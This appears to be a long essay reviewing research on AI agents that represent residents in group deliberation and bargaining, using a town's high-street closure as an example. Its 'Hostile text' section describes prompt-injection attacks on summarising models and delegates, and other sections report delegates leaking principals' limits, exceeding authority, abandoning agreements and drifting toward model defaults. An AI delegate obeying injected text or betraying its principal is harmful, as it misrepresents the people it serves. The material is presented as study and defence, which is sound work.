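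Both judges did agree that the platform's winners were the most representative, that the "be specific" statements were the most actionable, and that the counting rule made little difference. The source of the candidates seems to have mattered more, because the agents' favourite among 15 deliberately varied candidates did worse than the baseline. The platform's candidates came from agents told to find common ground, so the comparison can't separate the effect of who wrote the candidates from that of what the prompt asked for.

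As one remedy, Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winning text in more specific terms. On the high street, "quieter by day, accessible in the evening" might become a closure from eight in the morning to eight at night. The nurse's delegate has ranked only the first version, and the nurse may object to the second if her shift ends at seven. The delegates would therefore need to vote again on the rewritten text.

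### Agreement that comes too easily

Vague statements are one sign that delegates are not disagreeing enough, and immediate agreement is a more extreme one. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 deliberations about rules for AI swarms, which are groups of AI agents that work together. In each deliberation, five agents each represented a simulated person with a detailed life story. Each agent interviewed its person and then sent one message per round, while a separate agent drafted a policy of three to ten short rules. All 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

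Each simulated person had named the one rule they most wanted. 90% found it in their own group's policy, but 69% also found it in the policy of a group they had not belonged to. Having a delegate in the group therefore added about 22 percentage points, but most would have got their favourite rule without one. On a five-point scale, they rated their own group's policy 4.65 and the other group's 3.97.

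The 1,000 policies were also very similar. Of these, 916 required human approval for some actions, and only 35 protected agents that report a problem. Language models played the people as well as the delegates, so the similarity may reflect agreement among models more than among people.

The task also made it easy to agree, since a group could add one person's favourite rule without removing another's. When Anthis and colleagues instead had groups divide a fixed budget among four priorities, the outcomes varied more. Delegates for the high street could likewise all agree that it should be safe, quiet and easy to reach, and would come into conflict only when they had to set the hours. An organiser who wants to know whether agreement is real should make the delegates choose between things that people want.

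Weak advocacy is the other possible explanation, and testing it requires a comparison with real people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used records of 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle in an online chat. In the puzzle, participants see four cards and decide which ones to turn over to test a rule. Shao gave each participant's initial answer to an agent running on a DeepSeek model and had the agents hold the discussion again. Of the 45 human groups in which every person had spoken, 51% reached full agreement. The agents replaying those discussions did so 85% of the time in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% of the time in its reasoning mode.

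The agents might have agreed simply because they solved the puzzle, which has a correct answer. To check, Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern". The reasoning agents still agreed in 99% of groups, but in 74% of all groups they agreed on a wrong answer.

Shao also hid the agents' messages from one another while they worked on the original puzzle. In chat mode, agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it had come from exchanging messages. In reasoning mode, agreement fell only from 100% to 91%, because the agents mostly found the correct answer separately. Someone who saw only the final answers could not tell whether the agents had agreed by exchanging messages or by solving the puzzle separately.

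Jang and colleagues found a similar problem on political questions, which have no correct answer. They had groups of six agents discuss each question, and varied whether all six started with one view, all six started with the other, or the group was evenly split. On six of the seven questions, the groups ended up with similar positions regardless of where they had started, sometimes with a majority for a position that no agent had held at first. If the nurse's delegate behaved like this, its final position would mostly reflect the model rather than her views.

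A one-line reminder of the agent's starting position sharply reduced these changes. Reminders worked less well on Shao's puzzle. Telling agents to stay faithful to their role lowered agreement from 99% to 82% in chat mode but only from 100% to 96% in reasoning mode, and repeating their initial belief at every turn did not help further. In a 20-participant test based on a classroom discussion about AI in hiring, Shao's agents had the opposite fault, holding on to their opinions more firmly than the students had.

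Deliberation is pointless if a delegate never changes its position, but a delegate that changes its position too easily misrepresents its principal. The delegate can avoid both problems by passing new arguments, such as the one about the late bus, to its principal and keeping her position until she replies.

### Fixed positions and a changing text

Gudiño-Rosero tested a design in which the delegates' positions stay fixed and only the text changes. The agents represented 138 members of the Swiss parliament from six parties, using the knowledge graphs of the members' records. Within each party, the agents deliberated on 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026.

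Each agent first writes a position that matches the vote its lawmaker cast in parliament. A mediator model then writes four drafts of a party statement, each no longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Each agent notes what each draft gets right, leaves out and distorts, and adds a one-sentence verdict, which a program converts into a rating from 1 to 5. The draft with the highest average rating and the comments on it go back to the mediator for the next round. There are five rounds, and the agents never communicate with each other directly.

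Gudiño-Rosero grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by their votes. A statement covers a faction if the faction's agents rate it at least 3.75 on average. The table shows how often the drafts covered clearly more factions than the party's own press release. The third column gives the same measure using ratings based on the lawmakers' speeches about the proposals. The last column gives the correlation between the agents' ratings of the press releases and the speech-based ratings.

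| Party | Drafts covered more | Same test, using speeches | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not reported |

The results look strong for four parties, but the Liberals' advantage mostly disappears when the ratings come from speeches. For the Centre and the Swiss People's Party, the agents' ratings had little relation to what the lawmakers had said about the same proposals. The comparison also favours the drafts, because the agents that scored them had helped improve them over five rounds. The parties wrote their press releases to persuade voters, often by presenting a united front.

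Gudiño-Rosero points out that a statement can also mention a faction's concerns while hiding its disagreement. The Centre's simulated statement on a national climate fund calls climate protection and social justice important goals, then rejects the fund as a threat to fiscal discipline. Readers can't tell from this statement whether any of the party's lawmakers wanted the fund. Gudiño-Rosero proposes that future statements list the points of disagreement. A town could do the same by publishing how many delegates objected to the winning text and why.

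### Getting people to check

Keeping a delegate's position fixed helps only if the position is right, and the principal is best placed to judge that. On HABERMOLT, the nurse can edit an opinion, ask her agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it. She can also edit the agent's memory, rankings and proposed statements, and the platform then recalculates the group's result.

The nurse is away when her agent acts, so the platform sends her a weekly email. A model compares each action she hasn't reviewed with the agent's memory and estimates the risk that it misrepresents her. The email lists the riskiest action first. This comparison can't detect errors in the memory itself. If the memory wrongly records that she still works night shifts, an opinion based on that error will match the memory and be rated low risk. The email should therefore sometimes include an opinion picked at random.

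Of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. In the Cooperative AI Foundation essay, the builders explain the low number by saying that people don't bother to check when the outcome changes nothing. The builders had planned revision as an afterthought but came to consider it the most important part. They write that agents nobody returns to correct end up reflecting the company that made the model.

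Low and colleagues recorded only 12 exchanges in which users criticised an opinion and their agent rewrote it, about half of them after a special email that asked users to review risky opinions. One user complained, "I don't even know what this is saying." Some wanted weaker claims, such as "supporting" infrastructure in place of "essential", and others wanted the opinion to acknowledge a second position.

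The first two complaints are unsurprising, because the prompt forbids hedging and two-sided answers. The rule was meant to bring out each user's real position, but it probably made some delegates' opinions more extreme than their users'.

Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with a saved revision, and in two of those the user had to add substantial text by hand. In one of the other three, a user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up.

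Even experts tend to go along with an agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference each analyse data with an AI agent. At each of several decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip, without the specialist's knowledge. The specialists went along with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The weekly review should therefore ask for the nurse's own answer first, as in the test of her delegate.

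### What a correction should change

The easiest way to reduce corrections is to interview the nurse on the topic before her delegate writes anything. When she does correct something, the platform needs a way to record why. HABERMOLT cannot distinguish between an agent that misunderstood its user and a user who changed their mind, perhaps after reading the winning statement. Low and colleagues suggest letting people choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". If the delegate got it wrong, every opinion based on the same mistake is suspect, including old ones. If the nurse changed her mind, her earlier opinions were accurate when the delegate gave them, and only open deliberations need updating.

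Her move to day shifts fits neither option. The delegate understood her correctly and her values are the same, but a fact has changed. If she can give the date of the change, the platform can review only the opinions written since then.

To find those opinions, HABERMOLT needs a different kind of memory. It currently stores each person's views as one block of text. Editing that text changes the agent's future contributions but not its past ones, which the user has to find and fix one by one. Low and colleagues recommend splitting the memory into separate entries, each linked to the contributions it influenced. The Swiss knowledge graphs already do part of this, since they link each position to the votes and documents behind it.

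With such links, the nurse could correct one entry and see a list of affected opinions with a suggested revision for each. Once she had approved them, the platform would recalculate the results. If the deliberation is still open, it can continue with the new results. If it has closed, the council would need to know whether the correction changes the winner, but it can't keep reopening the question after it has put up the barriers. It could wait perhaps two weeks between the delegates' result and its own decision, tell every resident at the start of that period how their delegate ranked the options, and recalculate once at the end.

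## Keeping influence equal when delegates argue and bargain

Some residents may get more of what they want than others, even if each has one delegate with one seat. Suppose the shopkeeper's delegate writes long messages and never concedes anything, while the nurse's delegate writes two sentences and looks for a compromise. If another model then drafts rules for the high street from their discussion, the draft will probably be closer to the shopkeeper's view, even if both delegates describe their principals' views perfectly.

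### What gives a delegate more influence

Anthis and colleagues measured this effect in 5,947 simulated deliberations on their budget task. In this task, five delegates divide money among four priorities, and a separate model redrafts the budget after every round. All the topics concerned AI. For deepfakes, the priorities were better detection tools, teaching people to spot fakes, punishing those who post them, and letting people ask websites to remove them.

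The researchers randomised six things about each delegate: the length of its messages (about 5 to 100 words), how cooperative it was on a scale from 1 to 10, how analytical its arguments were, whether it stated the percentages its person wanted, its place in the speaking order, and which of five models it ran on. They measured influence by how similar the final budget was to the one the simulated person had wanted beforehand:

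similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

Suppose a person wants to give the four priorities 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group gives each 25%. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80.

Delegates had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated numbers or spoke later. Delegates running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, while those on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had about equal influence. Whether a delegate used step-by-step logic or emotional appeals made no clear difference.

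The researchers reported the size of these effects for another 6,000 deliberations, in which all the delegates ran on Gemini models.

| Change in the delegate | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 more words per message | 0.36 |
| One step less cooperative | 0.34 |
| States the person's real numbers | 2.45 |
| States exaggerated numbers | 2.12 |
| Speaks fifth instead of first | 1.75 |
| Runs on the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.28 |

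These gains are substantial compared with the 6.2 points that people gained on average from having a delegate in the group. The simulated people's preferred budgets had an average similarity of 75.0 to the budgets of their own groups and 68.8 to those of groups they had not joined. If the effects simply add up, which the researchers did not report testing, a fully cooperative delegate that wrote five words at a time, gave no numbers and spoke first would gain its person less than half a point. An uncooperative one that wrote 100 words, stated real numbers and spoke last would gain about 11.

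In the main experiment, exaggerating helped delegates less than giving their person's real numbers. In the Gemini experiment, the difference could have been chance. A delegate that exaggerated might ask for 100% when its person wanted 60% and the draft offered 40%. But these delegates had instructions to wait for the first draft, while the others could give their numbers from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that exaggerating from the first message would fail.

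One model wrote all the drafts, so the advantage of long messages may come partly from how that model weighs text, and it might be smaller with a different drafter. The researchers also varied each delegate's instructions independently, so the results don't show what would happen if every resident told their delegate to be uncooperative.

### Better models and tougher instructions

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect of using a better model to trade real people's belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them with $100 each. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

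For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Some of this advantage came at the other side's expense. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Similarly, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of three-player bargaining, notes that one player's use of AI changes the offers and payoffs available to the others.

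The employees did not notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed runs, 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. So if the nurse's delegate negotiates poorly, she may never complain, and the town can't rely on complaints to reveal unequal influence.

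Tough instructions made no significant difference to prices or to the chance of a sale, unlike in the budget deliberations. The participants chose their own instructions, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one. Buyers could also leave a stubborn seller and look elsewhere, while delegates in a budget discussion have to settle on something with the group they have. The high-street decision is more like the budget discussion, because residents can't walk away from the result.

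Even a description of the principal can affect how a delegate bargains. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) tested language models in games with a "green transition" outcome and a "tragedy" outcome. When the models had personas, over 99% of the stable outcomes they reached were green transitions, and they almost never reached the tragedy outcome, even in games where it had the highest payoff. Removing the personas allowed the Qwen models to choose it, but Llama and Mistral still did not. A delegate that knows its principal is a nurse might likewise concede more than one that knows only what she wants.

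### Bargaining without giving the principal away

A human agent who negotiates for someone has legal duties to that person. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) turned these duties into a test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which covers everyday deals such as refunds, bills and second-hand sales.

Suppose the nurse wants the high street to reopen to cars as early in the evening as possible. Her delegate may accept seven o'clock on its own, must ask her about anything later, and must never accept a time after nine. It would breach its duty of loyalty by agreeing to half past nine, and its duty to stay within its authority by agreeing to eight without asking her. It would breach confidentiality if it told the other delegates that she could live with nine, or revealed private facts such as a health condition.

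The benchmark has 252 situations, each played against seven tactics, including false urgency and hidden instructions in the other side's messages. A fixed program plays the other side. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the program offers exactly that and does not improve the offer. Other programs then check the negotiation record for breaches. An agent achieves "faithful success" if it reaches the right outcome, which is sometimes no deal, without breaching any of the three duties.

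Liu measures the quality of a deal by its surplus:

surplus = (value of the deal − value of the limit) / (value of the best possible deal − value of the limit)

If seven is the best time the nurse could get and nine is her limit, reopening at eight gives a surplus of 0.5 and reopening at nine gives 0. A simple hand-written program achieved faithful success in 92% of test scenarios, with an average surplus of 0.70. When Liu made the program add one sentence revealing the limit, the average surplus fell to 0.

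Seventeen open-weight language models achieved faithful success in 6% to 75% of scenarios, depending on the model. Of the 13,755 agreements they reached, 48% involved at least one breach. All but one of the models revealed the principal's limit more often than they accepted a deal beyond it. In a dispute over an internet bill, for example, one agent was offered $140, replied that its client needed $145 or more, and got exactly $145.

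Some agents also missed changes in their instructions. When the principal tightened the limit partway through, 13% of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one. The nurse's delegate could make the same mistake after she changed shifts.

Liu tried several remedies on one model. A checklist of duties in the prompt had no clear effect on faithful success. A program that blocked unauthorised deals removed nearly all of them, but it didn't read the agent's messages, so it couldn't prevent leaks. Stronger models may do better, since the test left out the leading commercial ones and ran the others with little or no reasoning. The scripted opponent also exploits a known limit more aggressively than current language models usually do.

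Strict confidentiality makes more sense in the sale of a bicycle than in a public decision. If every delegate hides what its principal could accept, the residents may miss a compromise that suits them all. Delegates could instead give these limits only to a mediator, which would use them to look for proposals while keeping the limits confidential.

### Turning private goals into a joint plan

More openness only partly solves the problem. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents shared a pool of resources such as wood and stone, and each agent had private projects that needed different combinations of them. The agents could send up to five messages each before separately submitting their orders. If the orders together exceeded the supply, neither agent earned anything.

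The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each model could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with full information. In the games where the agents' goals conflicted most, pairs earned 63% of the best joint total if they could talk and 18% if they could not. When their goals were fully compatible, they earned 87% if they could talk and 57% if they could not.

Yao and colleagues traced much of the remaining gap to a few behaviors. Agents often accepted an early proposal before learning what the other side needed, and sometimes split a resource equally even though their projects needed different amounts. They also repeated old allocations that were safe but poor. Orders exceeded the supply in 15.7% of rounds, and a model that reviewed the conversations judged that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 42% of those rounds. Some agents had forgotten a split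 they had proposed.

On the high street, the shopkeeper's delegate might promise evening access in return for more parking, then vote against the access. The platform could prevent this by recording each agreement in a fixed form, asking the principals to confirm it, and checking the delegates' votes against it.

For one pair of models, the researchers revealed each agent's projects to the other. This raised joint earnings from about 80% to 85% of the maximum, but the agents did not reach the best plan more often, and they repeated poor allocations about twice as often. A mediator that knows everyone's limits would therefore still need to compare several packages instead of developing the first one that seems acceptable.

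The tendency to accept early proposals also makes influence unequal. Sonnet accepted 44% of explicit proposals about what it should take, while GPT-5 mini accepted 21%. Going first may therefore help a delegate in a two-sided negotiation. In Anthis and colleagues' group discussions, however, delegates benefited from going last, perhaps because the drafting model wrote right after the last message.

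### How much people tell their delegates

A principal's own behaviour affects how well the delegate represents them. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, modelled this as a game between two people. Each has a position θ, a point on a line, and decides how much to reveal about it, from α = 0 (nothing) to α = 1 (everything). The delegate fills the gaps with a default μ, the AI system's assumption about people in general:

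delegate's position = λ(α) · θ + (1 − λ(α)) · μ

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The decision is the average of the two delegates' positions, and each person wants to minimise

loss = (θ − decision)² + c(α)

where c is the cost of informing the delegate in time, effort and privacy. This cost rises faster and faster, and becomes infinite at full disclosure. The model assumes that people tell the truth and choose only how much of it to reveal.

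Suppose 0 means keeping the high street open, 10 means closing it completely, and the default is 5. Chen and colleagues' numerical examples use λ = α and c = −ln(1 − α). With these formulas, the game has the following equilibria, in which neither person could do better by changing only how much they reveal.

| Residents' real positions | Share each reveals | Delegates' positions | Decision by delegates | Decision in person |
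|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 7 and 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.89 and 0.89 | 7.7 and 2.3 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 and 5.5 | 0.81 and 0 | 7.4 and 5 | 6.2 | 6.75 |

Chen and colleagues' main result is that people on opposite sides of the default reveal more than people on the same side, though no one ever reveals everything. Opponents compete to stop the decision from moving away from them, while allies rely on each other's effort. The two residents at 8 want the same thing, but their delegates settle on 7 because neither resident explains enough.

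In the last row of the table, which matters most for equality, the resident at 5.5 tells the delegate nothing, yet ends up closer to the decision than if the two residents had met in person. The resident at 8 takes time and gives up privacy to inform a delegate that still understates that position. People near the model's default position therefore get some influence without the effort that people far from it have to make. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, the people far from the default on contested policies were mostly Republicans.

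Real groups have more than two members, their opinions rarely fit on one line, and people don't know exactly how much others have revealed. But the model suggests making it easier for people to reveal their positions. A town could ask every resident the same few questions about the closure before any delegate speaks. The delegates would then depend less on the default, and a resident who relied on like-minded neighbours would do less harm to their shared cause. In the model, even imperfect delegates reduce the total loss if attending in person is burdensome enough.

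### When misleading one's own delegate pays

A principal can also lie to their own delegate about their goals. The delegate will then pursue the wrong thing, but the principal can still benefit if other delegates react to what it does. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied agents that repeatedly play the same game and learn which actions best serve the goals their users have entered.

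In one example, two firms each decide how much to produce, and both sell at a price equal to 1 minus their total output. Each firm's real cost is 1/2 per unit. If both firms enter their real costs, each agent produces 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36.

If one firm tells its agent that its cost is only ⅜, the agent produces more, and the other firm's agent responds by producing less. The firm that lied earns 1/32, which is 12.5% more than it would have earned by telling the truth. But the other firm can lie too. When each firm reports the cost that is best for it given the other's report, both report ⅖, each produces ⅕, and each earns 1/50, which is 28% less than if both had been honest.

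The lie works because it commits the agent to a course it would not choose if given the firm's real goals. Kolumbus and Nisan prove a more general result for games in which eliminating bad options step by step leaves a single outcome. In these games, a user has a reason to misreport if they would do better by committing to an action first and letting the others adapt than by playing honestly. In another of their examples, lying leaves both users better off.

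Language-model delegates do not learn in exactly this way, but the analysis also covers agents that reach equilibrium by other means. If the nurse tells her delegate that any closure after six is unacceptable, and the other delegates adapt to its refusals, she may get seven instead of eight. If everyone does this, the delegates may fail to reach an agreement even though an acceptable one exists.

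Misreporting can also benefit the person who does it when nobody adapts but the decision mechanism takes an average. Suppose five residents want the street to reopen at six, seven, eight, nine and ten in the evening. The average is eight. If the resident who wants ten claims to want midnight, the average moves to 8:24, but the median, or middle value, stays at eight.

Lying to a delegate can also harm the principal, though. A delegate with false instructions may refuse a deal its principal would have welcomed. On a platform such as HABERMOLT, where a delegate uses the same memory in many deliberations, a lie about the high street could also distort its position on buses. Testing the delegate against held-back answers would not necessarily expose the lie, because the principal could give the same false answers in the test.

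### Hostile text

A participant can also try to manipulate the model that writes the group's statement. In a thesis, Gudiño-Rosero tested this with opinions from the Habermas Machine project. Each test replaced one person's opinion with text designed to manipulate the model that summarised the group's views, then checked whether the summary still supported the majority's position.

Many of the summaries changed sides or became ambiguous. Closely divided groups were the most vulnerable, so an attacker would have the best chance on the questions where a small change matters most. Text written as an instruction generally worked better than emotional appeals or false expert endorsements. For most models, attacks also succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of conservative unionist parties than when they favoured those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

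In the defence, a filter removed suspicious text, another model reduced each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons, and the summarising model learned to count the stances before writing. These steps cut the share of summaries that changed position under attack from 57.9% to 20.2%, but they also changed about 15% of summaries when there had been no attack.

The filter caught 99% of the hostile texts but by itself only reduced the figure to 47.7%, so much of the remaining error probably came from the model struggling to identify the majority after the filter deleted one opinion. Training the model to count produced the largest improvement.

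Delegates that talk directly to one another can also be attacked through the messages they receive. The agents in Liu's benchmark followed instructions hidden in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them, depending on the model. A platform should therefore keep messages from other delegates separate from the principal's instructions, and should not let those messages authorise a vote.

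### Making influence more equal

Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, such as letting each delegate speak ten times, whenever it chooses, but nobody has tested how these affect the outcome. Since longer messages helped, the budget should also limit words. A tight limit on every message would favour people with simple views, because "keep it open" takes three words and the nurse's evening exception takes many more. A word limit for the whole discussion would let her delegate explain the exception once and be brief afterwards.

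Random speaking order is fair on average, but not necessarily in one discussion. With five delegates and three rounds, there is a 52% chance that the same delegate speaks last at least twice. Rotation is better because each delegate can speak once in every position over five rounds. The platform could also collect all the messages in a round before showing them to anyone, which would remove the advantage of replying last but make the discussion slower.

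Giving everyone the same model would prevent richer residents from buying a better negotiator, but it would also give every delegate the same weaknesses and default positions. In Yao and colleagues' most competitive games, Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together earned 80% of the maximum, compared with 64% for two copies of Sonnet and 68% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. A town could use several models of similar strength, assign them at random, and rotate them between decisions, but it should not let residents upgrade their own delegates.

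The models should also share the same bargaining style. If residents can make their delegates less cooperative, each has a reason to do so. In Anthis and colleagues' study with real people, participants with less cooperative delegates were relatively more in favour of being represented, which suggests some preference for such delegates. Some residents have more at stake and may reasonably want to press harder. The town could allow this by giving everyone 100 points to spread across the year's decisions. If the nurse put 40 on the high street, she would have 60 left for other issues.

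Voting limits the effect of persuasive talk more directly. If the town has to choose an hour, it can take the median of the times the principals have confirmed. Long messages then add no weight, and a resident who wants a late reopening gains nothing by claiming to want an even later one. Some voting rules lack this protection. Under the Borda rule, for example, a resident can help a favourite by falsely ranking its strongest rival last.

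Agents can also undermine a rule that rewards honesty. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a person bidding directly can't gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan report that people who use learning agents in repeated auctions of this kind have a reason to misreport. Delegates should therefore cast votes based on confirmed positions and not adapt them to one another over many rounds.

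A vote on its own loses the benefits of bargaining. Sixty residents who slightly prefer more parking would outvote forty who badly need evening access, even if a different layout could provide both. The delegates could first look for options that serve both groups, with a mediator writing them, and the town could then put those options to a vote. Some evidence supports using a mediator. When Gudiño-Rosero removed it and had each Swiss lawmaker's agent write its own statement, the winning statements represented fewer factions in all three parties tested.

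Delegates can repeat a discussion more easily than residents can repeat a meeting. Anthropic ran four versions of its market at once. A town could run the high-street discussion 20 times with the same confirmed positions, changing the speaking order and which model represents whom. If a closure until eight reaches the ballot in most runs, it probably reflects the residents' views. If it appears only when the shopkeeper's delegate speaks last or runs on the strongest model, the council should return to the residents' original answers before putting anything to a vote.

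## Judging whether a simulated parliament has a real one's legitimacy

Suppose the town follows all of this advice, its delegates choose a closure until eight in nearly every repeated run, and the council puts up the barriers. The shopkeeper, whose deliveries arrive at six in the evening, asks why anyone should obey a decision that no resident voted on.

The shopkeeper wants to know whether the decision creates a duty to keep the van out, and whether the council has a right to fine drivers who ignore it. The council might answer that residents are happy with the process, and a survey could check that, but their approval wouldn't settle either question. People have willingly accepted rulers who had no right to rule, and they complain about taxes that a legitimate parliament has passed.

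According to Suzanne Dovi in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld holds that acceptance by the relevant audience is enough to make someone a representative. Dovi points out that this allows for undemocratic representatives.

### Whether people accept it

Anthis and colleagues tested their delegates on real people as well as simulated ones. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses in advance. After excluding 68 people who failed an attention check, they had 746 participants, with quotas to match the American population by age, gender, race and party.

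Each participant went through three processes in random order, each time dividing a budget among four priorities in AI policy. In direct discussion, the participant argued with four AI agents that played other members of the public. With a delegate, the participant answered a few questions, and an agent then spoke for them in the same kind of discussion. In the single-AI process, one AI interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone. In final ratings from 1 to 10, participants gave direct discussion 7.6, the delegate 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

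In the study's headline result, delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. This figure comes from only one of three satisfaction measures. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Measure | Delegate above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
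| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The 58% deserves at least as much prominence as the headline figure, because it comes from participants who had tried all three processes and were comparing them. The difference in fairness between the delegate and direct discussion could be due to chance. All the percentages also depend on using the single AI as the baseline. That AI had interviewed the participants too, so an official who consulted nobody would probably have scored lower, and delegates would have looked better by comparison.

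Direct discussion in this study was also very different from a town meeting, because the participant was the only human in it. One participant found it hard to keep up with the bots. When the researchers asked participants to compare delegates with a discussion among people, opinion split evenly, but nobody had tried such a discussion in the study.

Participants mostly agreed that their delegate had represented them accurately, but their judgements of its accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. One participant "felt like I had no agency in the discussion", and another felt that the other agents had steamrolled their delegate. This suggests that people would still prefer to take part themselves even if delegates were more accurate, although the study did not identify what people were missing.

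The budgets were also only an exercise, so nobody lost anything. A better test of acceptance would use a real decision and survey the people whose side lost. They might be less accepting, especially since 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system to gain influence.

Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 IE University survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31% in Britain, 40% in the United States and above 75% in China. The survey came before ChatGPT, and some of the support may have come from dislike of politicians more than trust in software. Even a majority in favour would not settle whether such a system was legitimate, because people who opposed it would have to obey it too.

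### Authorisation and accountability

Pitkin separated a representative's right to the job from how well they do it. In Dovi's summary, that right rests on authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is how a representative gains the position, such as by election. Accountability is constituents' ability to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, or how responsive the representative is to constituents. A councillor who breaks every promise keeps her seat until the voters remove her. Likewise, being able to guess the nurse's opinion on everything doesn't give a stranger the right to vote on her behalf.

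Defenders of delegates often reply that elected politicians represent people badly. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, makes this case well. Voters express only a few broad preferences at elections and leave politicians to work out the rest. A popular ballot measure can fail because its wording is slightly off, and its supporters may wait years to try again. Hardly anyone has time to study the bills before a legislature, but an agent could read them all.

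Turnout is also a problem. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025), a review of research on AI and representation, reports that voting and party membership have declined most among people with low incomes and little education. If everyone had an equally good delegate, those people would have more say than they do now.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, oppose AI representatives but concede that politicians often represent voters poorly and that agents could follow people's preferences more faithfully. They call the experiment worth running. Greater fidelity gives the council a good reason to look at what the delegates predict, but it does not give the delegates the mandate that councillors have.

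The nurse can authorise her own delegate by signing up for certain topics and a fixed period, with the right to cancel. If the town enrols every resident who doesn't object, many will never read the letter, so the delegates' authority to vote would have to come from the body that passed the enrolment rule. If the town built delegates from old survey records without telling anyone, the people they were supposed to represent would not have authorised them.

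Accountability is harder to arrange. Voters can end a politician's career, but dismissing software doesn't punish it. Dovi describes an alternative to punishment, Jane Mansbridge's selection model, in which constituents choose a representative who already has independent reasons to do what the constituents want. A delegate that has passed a test against the nurse's own answers seems to fit this model. But selection works only if the representative stays much the same afterwards, and a supplier can update the software behind every delegate in town overnight.

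A person therefore has to answer for what the delegates do. Rymon describes two roles for humans who oversee automated decisions: taking responsibility for them and explaining them. Explaining can become a pretence if an official doesn't understand how the system reached its result and makes up a reason afterwards.

Those who lose a vote also need a reason to accept the result. Lazar and Manuali argue that people can accept defeat under majority rule because they can see how it works and that they lost. When a language model decides the outcome, nobody can inspect or reliably reproduce how it got from people's views to the result. They extend this objection to delegates, but it is weaker when a simple count of the delegates' votes decides the outcome, since anyone can repeat the count.

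The shopkeeper could still dispute the votes. A recount can settle a close election because the ballots record what voters did, but recounting predicted votes only confirms what the software predicted. If the shopkeeper doubts that 52 residents want the closure, the council has to ask the residents.

### Predicted consent and actual consent

When a delegate votes without the principal's confirmation, it acts on a prediction of what that person would have said. Dworkin examined how much such a prediction can justify in *The Original Position*, a 1973 essay on John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls had defended two principles by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

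In one of his examples, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The second player would have accepted a rule to abandon such hands if someone had proposed it before the game, but he never actually agreed to it, so he has broken no agreement. The argument for abandoning the hand is that doing so is fair, and his hypothetical agreement adds nothing to that argument.

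In another example, a man would have agreed on Monday to sell a painting for $100, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be wrong to force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

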